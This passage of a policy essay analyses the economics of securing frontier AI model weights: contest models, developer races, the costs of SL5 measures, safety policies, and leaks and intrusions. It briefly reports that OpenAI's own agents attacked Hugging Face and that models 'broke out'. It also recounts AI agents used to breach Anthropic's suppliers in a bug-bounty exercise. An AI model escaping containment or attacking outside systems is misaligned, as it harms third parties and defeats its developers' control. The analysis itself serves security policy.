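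This example has most of the first model's limits, and it also treats the step as fixed. Developers might find cheaper ways to reach the same level, or get part of the benefit by protecting only their most dangerous models. The first developer to buy the step may also fund research that makes it cheaper for the next.

### A thief who responds

Gordon and Loeb also assume that attackers try equally hard whether the target is worth $1 million or $1 trillion. But a state that wants the weights will probably try harder if they are more valuable.

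Economists model such situations as contests. In a simple version, the attacker spends a, the defender spends d, and the chance of theft is a/(a + d), so equal spending gives a 50 percent chance. The attacker would gain V_A from a theft and the defender would lose V_D. For a developer that cares only about its own losses, V_D equals L.

An extra dollar from the attacker raises the chance of theft by d/(a + d)², which is worth V_A times that much to it. An extra dollar from the defender lowers the chance by a/(a + d)², which is worth V_D times that much. Each side stops when its extra dollar is worth only a dollar. At that point V_A × d equals V_D × a, so the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes. The chance of theft is therefore:

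V_A/(V_A + V_D)

The table gives some results, with all sums in billions of dollars.

| Attacker's stake | Defender's stake | Attacker spends | Defender spends | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 20% |
| 10 | 40 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 20% |
| 5 | 40 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 11% |
| 5 | 200 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 83% |

When both stakes double, both sides spend twice as much and the chance of theft stays at 20 percent, even though the developer is spending $3.2 billion more on security. In the Gordon-Loeb formula, by contrast, doubling L would cut the remaining risk by about 30 percent. So if models become more valuable to developers and to foreign governments at the same rate, rising security budgets are not evidence that the weights are getting safer.

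Doubling only the defender's stake cuts the risk by almost half, partly because the attacker spends less when it is less likely to succeed. This effect is stronger if the defender also counts $180 billion of other people's losses, as in the fourth row. The defender then spends only $1.6 billion more than in the first row, but the chance of theft falls from 20 to 2.4 percent because the attacker nearly gives up. Ignoring E is therefore especially harmful when attackers consider how determined the defender is.

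The last row is the most worrying for weights, because it could describe an intelligence service that runs a stolen model in secret. If the service stood to gain $5 billion and the developer to lose $1 billion, the theft would succeed five times out of six. But a developer can't know which thief it will face, so the security it adds for fear of a more damaging theft would also give it some protection against this one.

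Larger companies seem to draw more attacks, as Kamiya and colleagues found. In Italian surveys that Abrardi and colleagues describe, 19.5 percent of companies with fewer than 50 employees reported a cyberattack in the previous five years, compared with over 30 percent of larger ones. But small companies may fail to notice or report attacks, and large ones have more computers to attack, so the difference doesn't prove that attackers respond to value.

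The contest is much cruder than the square-root formula in one respect, because only the ratio of the two budgets matters. Real defences can cost far less to build than to break. If a dollar of defence counted for as much as five dollars of attack, the chance of theft in the first row would drop from 20 percent to under 5 percent. If the attacker had the advantage, perhaps because it needs only one way in while the defender has to guard them all, the chance would be higher. The contest also assumes that there is only one attacker and that each side knows the other's stake. Several states may try at once, and hackers who break into one company can use what they learn against the next.

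### Sending the thief to a rival

A thief who responds to security can also choose a different victim. Companies can then spend more on security than is good for them as a group, whereas the usual worry is that they spend too little.

In the simplest case, two developers have equally good models, and one thief will rob whichever is easier to rob. If one developer spends another $100 million on security, the thief goes to the other. If the other then spends the same amount, the two are equally easy to rob again, and they have spent $200 million without preventing a theft. Each had a good reason to spend the money, because the extra security pushed a loss onto the other developer.

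*Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) analyses this kind of "arms race" among connected organisations. Each organisation chooses its chance of being immune to an infection, and the attacker strikes where it will do the most damage. In an example with two organisations, each picks an immunity of 0.66, although 0.63 would be best for the two together. This overinvestment is small, and if the attacker finds it very hard to favour one target over another, the organisations underinvest again, because each ignores the protection its own security gives its neighbours.

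Acemoglu and colleagues also found that organisations can overspend on security when no attacker chooses a target. They describe a hub connected to four other organisations, with an infection starting at random in one of the five. If the hub is careless, the other four may each protect themselves completely. Protecting the hub would be far cheaper and would stop the infection from spreading between them. By their cost formula, the five together spend about three times as much as they would in the best arrangement. Frontier developers that rely on the same careless supplier could overspend in a similar way.

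There is little evidence on whether targeted attacks cause overspending. In *Interdependent Risk and Cyber Security*, Shim (2010) predicted that companies would overinvest against targeted attacks and underinvest against untargeted ones such as viruses. But in Korean survey data from 2007 and 2008, companies hit by targeted attacks invested less than those hit by untargeted ones. This seems to contradict the prediction, although attackers may have picked companies that were already spending little.

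Diversion probably matters less for most state attacks on frontier developers, because a leading state can mount enough SL4-class operations to attack every one of those developers. It can mount far fewer SL5-class operations, so one developer's better defences might well divert those to another. Even then, a state that wanted the best model, or one with a particular ability, might not settle for a rival's.

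Developers can spend more on security than is best for them as a group and still spend too little once losses to others are counted. Acemoglu and colleagues count only losses to organisations in the network when they calculate the best level of security. In their example with two organisations, the best immunity is 0.63 and the organisations choose 0.66. If outsiders also lost a fifth as much as the victim from each infection, the best immunity would rise to about 0.67, slightly above what the organisations choose. If outsiders lost as much as the victim, it would be 0.75.

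## What does strong security cost a developer that is racing its rivals?

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the cost of security is the money a company spends on it. Strict security rules also slow a frontier developer's research while its rivals carry on. Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI until 2024, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) that slower research and delayed products are a larger burden than the staff, hardware and software a company has to pay for. The blog ailabwatch, which follows developers' safety plans, takes the same view of SL5, though it relies on its author's impressions from conversations with security specialists.

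### How a rule becomes a delay

The simplest way to protect weights from insiders, and from hackers who have stolen an insider's login, is to let fewer people handle them. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Everyone who loses access has to ask a colleague for help or do without, so fewer people can contribute to the work.

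Under the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, the most sensitive weights would stay in "weight enclaves", groups of computers inside a network with no internet connection. Only programs that had passed testing and been cryptographically signed could run there. The draft bans interactive coding in the enclaves, where a person types a command, looks at the result and then decides what to type next. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need direct access to its weights and often work this way. An investigation with ten such steps might take them an afternoon. If testing and signing each new program took half a day, the same investigation would take a working week.

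Physical security rules would add further delays. Two people with the highest clearance would have to be present in any secure area, and everyone else, including outside technicians, would need an escort. Each enclave would have to fit in a single facility, and large data transfers between enclaves would have to be made on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. They speculate that some kinds of training could still work if staff carried the updates between sites once a day.

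Dividing research into closed compartments also slows work, because each employee learns only what their own project requires. As Brundage points out, this means fewer "eyeballs" are on each problem. One team might spend three weeks on a training fault without knowing that another team fixed it a year earlier. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because open discussion can lead to breakthroughs.

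Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of American government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She thought other government practices would also suit them badly, because security clearances take too long, many important researchers are not American citizens, and few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. Brundage notes that researchers can join a nearby competitor if the rules annoy them enough.

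Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these rules slows research. Of the SL4 and SL5 measures, RAND's experts disagreed most about those likely to greatly reduce productivity.

### Guesses at the price of SL5

The published figures for SL5 are rough, and they measure different things.

| Figure | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A third of an AI company's budget | Ladish, 2024 | His own guess, which he called poorly calibrated |
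| Up to five years of research and development | RAND's interim work, as Ladish described it in 2024 | He could not check it |
| At least a couple of years of preparation | ailabwatch | An impression from conversations |
| Ready by 2028 or 2029, then switched on within six months | Thiergart and colleagues, 2026 | A goal, not a forecast |
| Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale facilities | Nevo, 2025 | No breakdown |

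RAND's final report is less specific than Ladish's five years, saying only that some of the measures "may require years to implement". Still, five years from early 2024 would be early 2029, about when the task force behind the draft standard hopes to be ready.

Nevo's figure is for data centres that the American government would own and run with private partners. It probably includes chips and buildings that any large data centre needs, so the extra cost of security could be much smaller. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so the largest developers could afford even the full sum over a few years. If Ladish's third applied to computing spending at that rate, it would come to about $13 billion a year.

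A delay could cost a similar amount. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 13 percent a month, to $16.8 billion. A delay that pushed all of that growth back by one month would have reduced third-quarter sales by about $2 billion, enough to employ 4,000 security engineers for a year at $500,000 each. This estimate is probably too high for a delay to a single model, because existing models would have kept attracting customers. But it leaves out the sales the company would lose in later quarters if it never caught up.

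### A certain delay against a possible theft

When Brundage wrote, he thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. Suppose a developer is four months ahead and could improve its security at the price of a one-month delay. Without the improvement, there is a 10 percent chance that someone will steal its weights this year and that its closest rival will end up with them, which would wipe out the lead. With the improvement, theft is impossible. (All of these figures are invented, and the last assumption is generous.)

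If the developer accepts the delay, it will be three months ahead at the end of the year. If it refuses, it has a 90 percent chance of being four months ahead and a 10 percent chance of having no lead, for an average lead of 3.6 months. A developer that cares only about its average lead will refuse. It would accept only if the chance of theft were above 25 percent, because the delay shortens its lead by one month and a theft would shorten it by four.

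A more valuable lead does not change this decision. If each month of lead is worth $1 billion, the delay costs $1 billion and the expected loss from theft is $400 million. At $10 billion a month, the delay costs $10 billion and the expected loss is $4 billion. In Gordon and Loeb's model, a larger private loss justifies more security because security costs the same however valuable the asset is. But when a developer gives up part of its lead to improve security, the cost of security rises with the value of what it protects. This seriously weakens the argument that developers will protect their weights because the weights are worth so much.

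The developer might still accept the delay if the improvement lasts. Over three years, a 10 percent yearly risk adds up to a 27 percent chance of at least one theft. Without the improvement, its lead would then average 2.9 months, slightly less than the three months it could have for certain. However, many security rules slow work for as long as they apply. A developer that works 10 percent more slowly loses 1.2 months a year, so three years of such rules would use up 3.6 months of its four-month lead.

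The decision also changes if the developer expects its lead to grow, as in Banerjee's example of an unreleased model that speeds up research. If the lead would otherwise reach 12 months by the end of the year, a theft could erase all 12, and a one-month delay is worth accepting when the chance of theft is above about 8 percent. The delay has to come early, because once research runs at five times its normal speed, a one-month pause loses five months of work at the normal pace.

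A spy agency that only used stolen weights in secret would not wipe out the developer's lead, so the developer would have no selfish reason to accept any delay to stop it. The people harmed by the agency might think a delay worthwhile. If a theft would cost others $10 billion and each month of lead is worth $1 billion, the expected loss to everyone is $1.4 billion, more than the $1 billion cost of a one-month delay. The true difference is smaller, because customers also lose something when they wait a month for a better model.

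Anthropic accepted a delay of more than a month, perhaps because it thought a theft was fairly likely, expected the protection to last for years, or took other people's losses into account.

### Why no developer wants to go first

Much of the harm from a delay comes from falling behind rivals, and a developer does not fall behind if its rivals accept the same delay. The table applies the earlier figures to two developers with similar models. Strict security sets a developer back one month, and lax security sets it back an average of 0.4 months through theft by someone else. Each entry gives the change in the first developer's position, in months.

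| | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is strict | 0 | −1 |
| Developer is lax | +0.6 | −0.4 |

The developer is 0.6 months better off with lax security whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both choose lax security and lose 0.4 months each, although neither would lose anything if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Ladish described the developers' situation as a "tragedy of the commons" and expected that even if a few companies spent heavily on security, others would not. In reality, both developers would lose some sales from a joint delay, and competitors outside the agreement, including Chinese ones, would gain a month on them.

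In their 2025 safety policies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made some promises conditional on what other developers did. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and stayed more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind said its adoption of planned measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if another developer went ahead without equivalent safeguards, and would then urge the US government to regulate.

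ailabwatch, which quotes these clauses, points out that companies' security is opaque. A company can't simply demonstrate its security level even if it wants to, so its rivals will reasonably suspect it of cutting corners. The blog proposes that each developer at least announce what security it would think appropriate if it had no competitors, and admit when it falls short. That would cost very little, but it would not stop anyone from falling short. A mandatory standard might, if inspectors could check compliance.

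Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, doubts that the leading companies will slow down voluntarily. In a post quoted by the Indian Express, he wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. He added that they care more about moving fast than about being secure, even against America's greatest adversaries. When asked about its employees' security concerns, OpenAI said that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

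DePue was giving his opinion of other people's motives, and it is too strong as a general rule. In August 2026, according to one of the newspaper's sources, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. This took them off other work, so OpenAI did give up some speed, though only after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Brundage's description seems more accurate. He says companies tighten security gradually and do as much as they think they can manage, which won't be enough to stop the most capable states. He thinks a company could tolerate most individual measures, but not anything that slowed its research or products by, say, 50 percent.

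### Guarding the weights before the ideas

Brundage argues that developers should concentrate on securing the weights of their most capable models and accept that many of their ideas will leak. This is his reply to the "security doomer", his half-joking name for someone who thinks that AI can't be protected from sophisticated states, or that protecting it would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Ideas leak easily because one can fit in a sentence or two. Weights are easier to protect because they fill terabytes and hardly anyone, even among researchers, needs to handle them directly. Most employees only need to send the model questions or train it further, and they can do both through a restricted interface that never gives them the files.

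He compares weights to the private keys that secure internet traffic. Some of these keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, and billions of people depend on them, but the companies that hold them routinely keep them safe because so few people need access to them. RAND also thinks that restricted interfaces can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity.

Model weights are large files, so a developer can slow their theft by installing hardware that limits how fast data leaves the building. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and a typical answer takes up 5 kilobytes. A thousand researchers who each read 100 answers a day need only 500 megabytes a day. If the hardware limits outgoing data to that amount, a thief would need 4,000 days, or about 11 years, to get the weights out. But if the same model gives customers a billion answers a day, 5 terabytes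 leave the building daily, and a thief who hid the weights in 1 percent of that traffic would need only 40 days.

This may be one reason RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The limits seem best suited to unreleased models, whose theft could also cost a developer the most.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that strong protection for ideas would disrupt daily work more than strong protection for weights. They suggest that a developer could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its algorithmic insights. That would leave valuable secrets exposed, since by their account better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Brundage answers that stolen ideas are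 useful only to someone with enough computing hardware to use them, and that governments can control hardware more easily than ideas. This is much less reassuring about China than about a small group of criminals.

Guarding only the weights is not cheap either. Confidential computing uses chip features to keep data encrypted except inside the processor using it. In 2025 these features did not work at the scale of a large model, so Brundage wanted urgent investment in them. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps a year later. For example, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on a separate processor, and commercial designs are generally based on the assumption that nobody will physically attack the chip.

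### Spreading the cost

Developers don't each have to invent these protections. Brundage proposes that governments and philanthropists pay for research on confidential computing and for free, well-documented designs for secure interfaces. A company that paid for this research alone would bear the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit, which is a common reason for governments to fund research. Some tools also save time once built. Single sign-on, which lets an employee use one login for many programs, is safer and more convenient than a dozen passwords.

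The SL5 task force tries to share the work. IST, which hosts the task force, lists about 50 participants from AI developers, chip makers, data centre operators and government in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. By March 2026 the task force's technical group alone had 100 members. The task force wants developers to be able to switch on SL5 quickly when they decide they need it. Nevo argues that preparing this option does not in itself slow AI progress, because a developer can build the tools now and leave them off. Some preparations can't wait, because chip makers have to design security features into a chip before they manufacture it.

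In the example of the four-month lead, if preparation cut the delay from a month to a week, the improvement would be worthwhile when the chance of theft was above about 6 percent, instead of 25 percent. The rules would still slow daily work once they were in force. They might slow it less if AI systems did most of the research themselves, which is the main situation the draft standard is meant for. Under the draft standard, models could run experiments in confined parts of the isolated network without full human review of the code, and fewer people would then need to go near the weights.

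Some customers may also pay for security. ailabwatch thinks a developer that adopted SL5 when its rivals did not might gain by becoming the American government's preferred supplier. Brundage suggests that the government consider whether confidential computing is available when it awards contracts. Thiergart suggests cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for developers that reach SL4 or SL5. Any of these would give a developer something in return for the time it loses.

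Government contracts would have to be very large to make up for a serious delay. Nevo cites a value of $4.6 billion for AI-related federal contracts in August 2023. They have probably grown a good deal since then, but Anthropic alone took in more than three times that sum in the third quarter of 2026.

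## What have frontier developers done to protect their weights?

If the value of their weights gave frontier developers enough reason to protect them, developers should by now have promised strong protection, paid for it and kept intruders out. The promises are the easiest of these to check, because the largest developers publish safety policies that cover security.

### Which attackers the promises cover

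The companies revise these policies often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Developer | Stated protection for weights | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Defences designed to stop most attackers | States that single Anthropic out, and many insiders |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A "High" security standard for dangerous models, with a stricter "Critical" one to follow | Any statement of which attackers either standard should stop |
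| Google DeepMind (2025) | Security from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on the model's abilities | Any firm promise, because these are recommendations |
| Meta (February 2025) | For the most dangerous models, access for a few experts only and protection against theft | Protection that isn't technically feasible or commercially practical |
| xAI (August 2025) | Defences that xAI says are enough to stop a motivated thief without state backing | States |

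None of the five companies promises in these policies to withstand a leading state's top-priority operations, which would require SL5. Google DeepMind recommends the highest levels, about SL4 once models do AI research with almost no human involvement and about SL3 slightly before that, but it doesn't explain how it would reach them. OpenAI lists sensible practices, but an outsider couldn't tell which attackers they would stop. xAI's claim is specific, but outsiders can't easily check it.

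Meta's condition comes closest to the economists' picture of a self-interested company, which weighs the cost of security only against its own losses.

### How Anthropic's standard changed

Anthropic has rewritten its policy more openly than the others, so its changes are easier to follow. The first version, from September 2023, matched levels of dangerous ability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

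Anthropic's public history of the policy (2026) includes its October 2024 plans for the third level, ASL-3. Employees would no longer have standing access to the weights. To get temporary access, they would have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get another employee's approval. The company also planned to search its premises regularly for listening devices and to plant fake weights that would expose intruders.

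Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop political hackers, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state hackers who attack many targets at once with known methods. It did not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, nor about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. This is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale of security levels.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard. Until then, the only insiders it excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or compromised by a state. Anyone who could request access to systems that process the weights counted as sophisticated. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic called the revision minor, but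 the timing suggests that the company could not have met the broader standard by the release date.

The exception could matter a great deal, because an outsider can bribe or threaten an insider, or steal a login. To use invented figures, if 200 employees could request access and each had a 0.1 percent chance per year of helping a thief, knowingly or not, the chance that at least one did so would be about 18 percent a year. With 20 employees, it would be about 2 percent. Requiring a second person's approval lowers the risk in both cases, because one compromised employee is no longer enough. An insider could therefore not necessarily take the weights, even though the exception means that Anthropic did not promise to stop insiders.

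### From a promise to a recommendation

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it replaced the whole policy. Under the previous version, the next security level, ASL-4, was supposed to protect the weights from states. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends that developers adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could stand in for the few specialists able to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's own plan for these models is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more of the ways people might misuse them. Anthropic also recommends about SL4 for models that could automate the work of large research teams, but doesn't include that level in its own plan. It says it "cannot commit"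 to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic has made some promises that apply only if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same, because of the prisoner's dilemma that Ladish and others describe. It argues that if one developer stopped to improve its protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. Anthropic would prefer third parties, ideally backed by national regulation, to judge whether each developer's protections are adequate. Developers covered by such a system would not have to defend their weights against one another.

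This is unusually direct evidence of an incentive gap. Anthropic has named the level of security it thinks the world will need but declined to promise it unilaterally. It has other reasons for caution, since promising a level that nobody yet knows how to reach could force it to stop work altogether. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Its delay of more than a month to strengthen its safeguards suggests that it sometimes does more than its policy requires.

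### What Anthropic has set out to build

Anthropic (2026) publishes dated security goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and reports whether it has met them. The goals aren't binding, but they show where the company has put its effort.

In February 2026, Anthropic planned research on how to withstand the world's best-resourced attackers. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), one project was to build a small imitation of its own research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks and strict physical controls, and see how much this slowed people down. Ten days before the first phase was due on 15 May, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September so that it could put more people on general security improvements. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, by which time powerful AI might have arrived.

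By October Anthropic was more optimistic. It had built prototypes, listed the controls it would need and begun using some of them. It planned to start running finished models in isolated environments soon. It had paid less attention to physical security because it prioritized other work. The prototypes were meant to measure how much productivity would be lost. Nobody else seems to have measured this, but Anthropic's update gives no figure.

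The second project developed a way to mark a model's outputs so the company can check which weights produced them. Anthropic now does this for all its internal traffic. It would help catch someone who had secretly altered a model, but it wouldn't stop anyone from copying one.

Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of its long list of general improvements by 1 July 2027. It keeps most of the list secret so as not to help attackers. By January 2027 it also wants central records of all its critical development work, with AI searching them for signs of theft or sabotage. Anthropic thinks its models might automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, at which point its own recommendation is to have SL4 security. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the general improvements could still be months from completion.

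*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on protecting the models that developers use internally, puts frontier developers at about SL3 today. It credits Anthropic with some measures typical of SL4, such as letting only approved programs run and limiting how much data can leave its network, though the company enforces that limit with network software rather than dedicated hardware. The rating is one specialist's judgment, not the result of an inspection. Still, it matches the level Ladish expected developers to reach through their own incentives.

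The essay presents models that developers never release as a greater concern. Some have had their safeguards removed, and others have had extra training in dangerous subjects, so that researchers can test what they are capable of. A thief who took one of these wouldn't need to remove the safeguards. OpenAI promises extra protection during development for models that reach, or that it expects to reach, its highest danger category. However, a company may never test an internal variant closely enough to know that it belongs there. Unreleased models are also the ones whose theft could harm a developer most, so one would expect a self-interested developer to guard them especially well. According to the essay, companies have published few details on how they do so.

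### Leaks by people who had permission

The clearest leaks of model weights began with someone the developer had trusted. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies but defended its policy of sharing models with researchers, and in July it published the next version, Llama 2, for nearly everyone to use.

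In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model built on Llama 2. He didn't demand its removal and jokingly suggested that the person who posted it might credit Mistral.

These are probably the one or two irreversible leaks that RAND counted. Neither seems to have cost the developer much, since Meta makes its money from advertising and Mistral already had better models. Their relaxed replies are consistent with these small private losses, and are weak evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic would respond to losing their best model. Mistral's model got out through an outside company that had less to lose than the owner, as the F-35 plans did.

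### What intruders and insiders have reached

Google has enormous resources and a great deal to lose, yet it took many months to notice an engineer copying its AI secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted the former engineer of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology for the benefit of China. The documents mostly concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not model weights. Prosecutors said he copied files for about a year, from 2022 to 2023, and Google began investigating him only in December 2023. Google said it found the theft itself and quickly referred it to the authorities.

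OpenAI has had several intrusions. In 2023 an outsider broke in and took details about GPT-4, then its best model. OpenAI told The Indian Express, which carried a Reuters investigation, that the hacker had reached only internal chat channels open to the whole company. The public didn't learn of this until The New York Times reported the break-in in July 2024. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which warned that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members after the break-in.

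Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that other employees had also raised security concerns with its leaders and board since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI stored most of its code in one place, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Three of the five people said that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments in which researchers test new models. OpenAI said that it now conducts such reviews and keeps much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls. It also said that the shared code store doesn't contain the weights.

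In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to get into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there into some internal systems, including that store of shared code. OpenAI thanked them for reporting it and said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely.

On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen. It charged him with hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that executives used. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. A court has yet to decide whether he is guilty. OpenAI said its recent actions showed that its security programme was identifying risks and "responding decisively".

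A recorder in a meeting room could capture plans, business secrets and perhaps a research insight, but not weights. In 2024, Anthropic planned regular searches for such devices, so at least one developer already thought the threat was realistic.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* lists three security lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In March, a misconfigured website revealed information about Mythos Preview before Anthropic meant to announce it. Later that month, the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day Anthropic released it to a limited set of organisations. Unauthorised use of a model is much less serious than theft of its weights, because the developer can cut off access. But Anthropic had limited the release because it considered the model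 dangerous, and within hours it lost control of who could use it.

The most discussed intrusion at Anthropic came from Cathedral Systems, a security start-up founded by former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. Cathedral was taking part in a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Its staff tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Its AI agents then got in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. They reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal chat messages, which Cathedral says included discussions of Anthropic's most advanced models.

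Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered some sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached source code or weights. The company's monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic closed off the access the same day. It switched off the affected services until their suppliers repaired them, and found no sign that anyone else had used the same weaknesses, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security risk and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

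Both companies have something to gain from their version of events, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the American government and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Alex Stamos, the head of information security at Cognition, another AI company, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought they showed a gap in how Anthropic dealt with its software suppliers.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported that anyone reached the weights in these intrusions. Chat messages, documents and code were easier to get at. This is roughly what one would expect if developers were following Brundage's advice to prioritize protecting the weights, but also if companies disclosed smaller losses and either kept quiet about worse ones or never discovered them.

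### Moving engineers to security

No frontier developer seems to publish how much it spends on protecting its weights, so the best public evidence of effort is two staffing decisions from August 2026. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development at OpenAI, reportedly moved a quarter of the company's production engineers, but nobody has published how many people that was.

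If each of Anthropic's 150 engineers costs $500,000 a year, together they cost $75 million, or about 0.1 percent of the company's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The products they could have built instead may have been worth much more. But only part of their work would protect the weights, because reliability includes keeping the service running and privacy mainly concerns customers' data. Similarly, some of OpenAI's security work may be meant to keep its own models from breaking out, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. That work can also help protect the weights, because a barrier that keeps a model from reaching the internet can make it harder for a thief to get the weights out.

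The order of events gives some idea of why developers act when they do.

| Step | What came before it | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adopts ASL-3 (May 2025) | Its models were nearing a danger threshold | Capability threshold |
| Anthropic stops promising SL4-type security on its own (February 2026) | Competitors had made no equivalent promise | Cost of acting alone |
| Anthropic puts general security ahead of long-term research (May 2026) | Three lapses in March and April | Possibly the lapses |
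| OpenAI reassigns a quarter of its production engineers (August 2026) | The Hugging Face attack and the Hacktron intrusion, both in July | Incidents |
| Anthropic moves about 150 engineers (August 2026) | The same events at its main competitor | Unclear |
| Anthropic sets goals for protecting data centres (October 2026) | It was building more of its own | More to protect |
| OpenAI announces a new round of security work (November 2026) | The arrest over the recorder, and questions from Reuters | Incidents |

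Only the first of these steps clearly followed a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's best model at the time did not require ASL-3, but that the company was preparing for models that might. The threshold concerned help with weapons, which mostly threatens people outside the company. So the best-documented improvement in weight security began with concern about external losses (E), although protecting the weights also served Anthropic's own interests.

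The last step is the most informative about the role of reputation. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that it would test its defences in a joint project with Cathedral, the company that had just embarrassed Anthropic. The announcement came after Reuters had asked for comment on complaints from OpenAI employees. OpenAI may have been planning the project for weeks, but the request from Reuters gave it a reason to announce the project that day.

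The effect of commercial value on security is harder to detect because that value was rising the whole time. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. If value alone drove security, spending on it should have risen fairly steadily, and outsiders might not have noticed. Sudden reassignments of staff look more like reactions to bad news than to rising value.

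Even a company that cared only about the value of its weights would spend more on security after an intrusion, because it would learn that its systems were easier to enter than it had thought. In Gordon and Loeb's model, this raises v. If the large developer in the earlier example learned that its chance of theft was 40 percent rather than 20, it should spend $273 million instead of $190 million, as if its potential loss had doubled. But OpenAI's employees had been reporting weaknesses for years, and a company strongly motivated to protect its secrets would have had reason to investigate before outsiders got in.

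### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of a frontier developer's weights being stolen, and none seems to have emerged by November 2026. This excludes leaks such as LLaMA's, since Meta had handed out the weights itself.

The absence of confirmed cases could mean that the defences work. It could also mean that thieves have succeeded without anyone noticing, or that companies have noticed and said nothing. The most capable states may also not have tried very hard yet, perhaps because distillation gives them much of what they want or because they lack the chips to run a large model.

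How reassuring the lack of publicly reported thefts should be depends mainly on how often a theft would become public. Suppose five developers all have either strong defences, with a 2 percent yearly chance of theft at each company, or weak ones, with a 30 percent chance (all these figures are invented). Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely then sees three years pass without a publicly reported theft. If every theft became public, weak defences would almost certainly have led to at least one report, so this person should now be 99 percent confident that the defences are strong. If only one theft in ten became public, they should be about 61 percent confident, up from 50 percent. The second case is probably closer to the truth for the attackers that matter most, intelligence services, because they have strong reasons to hide a theft.

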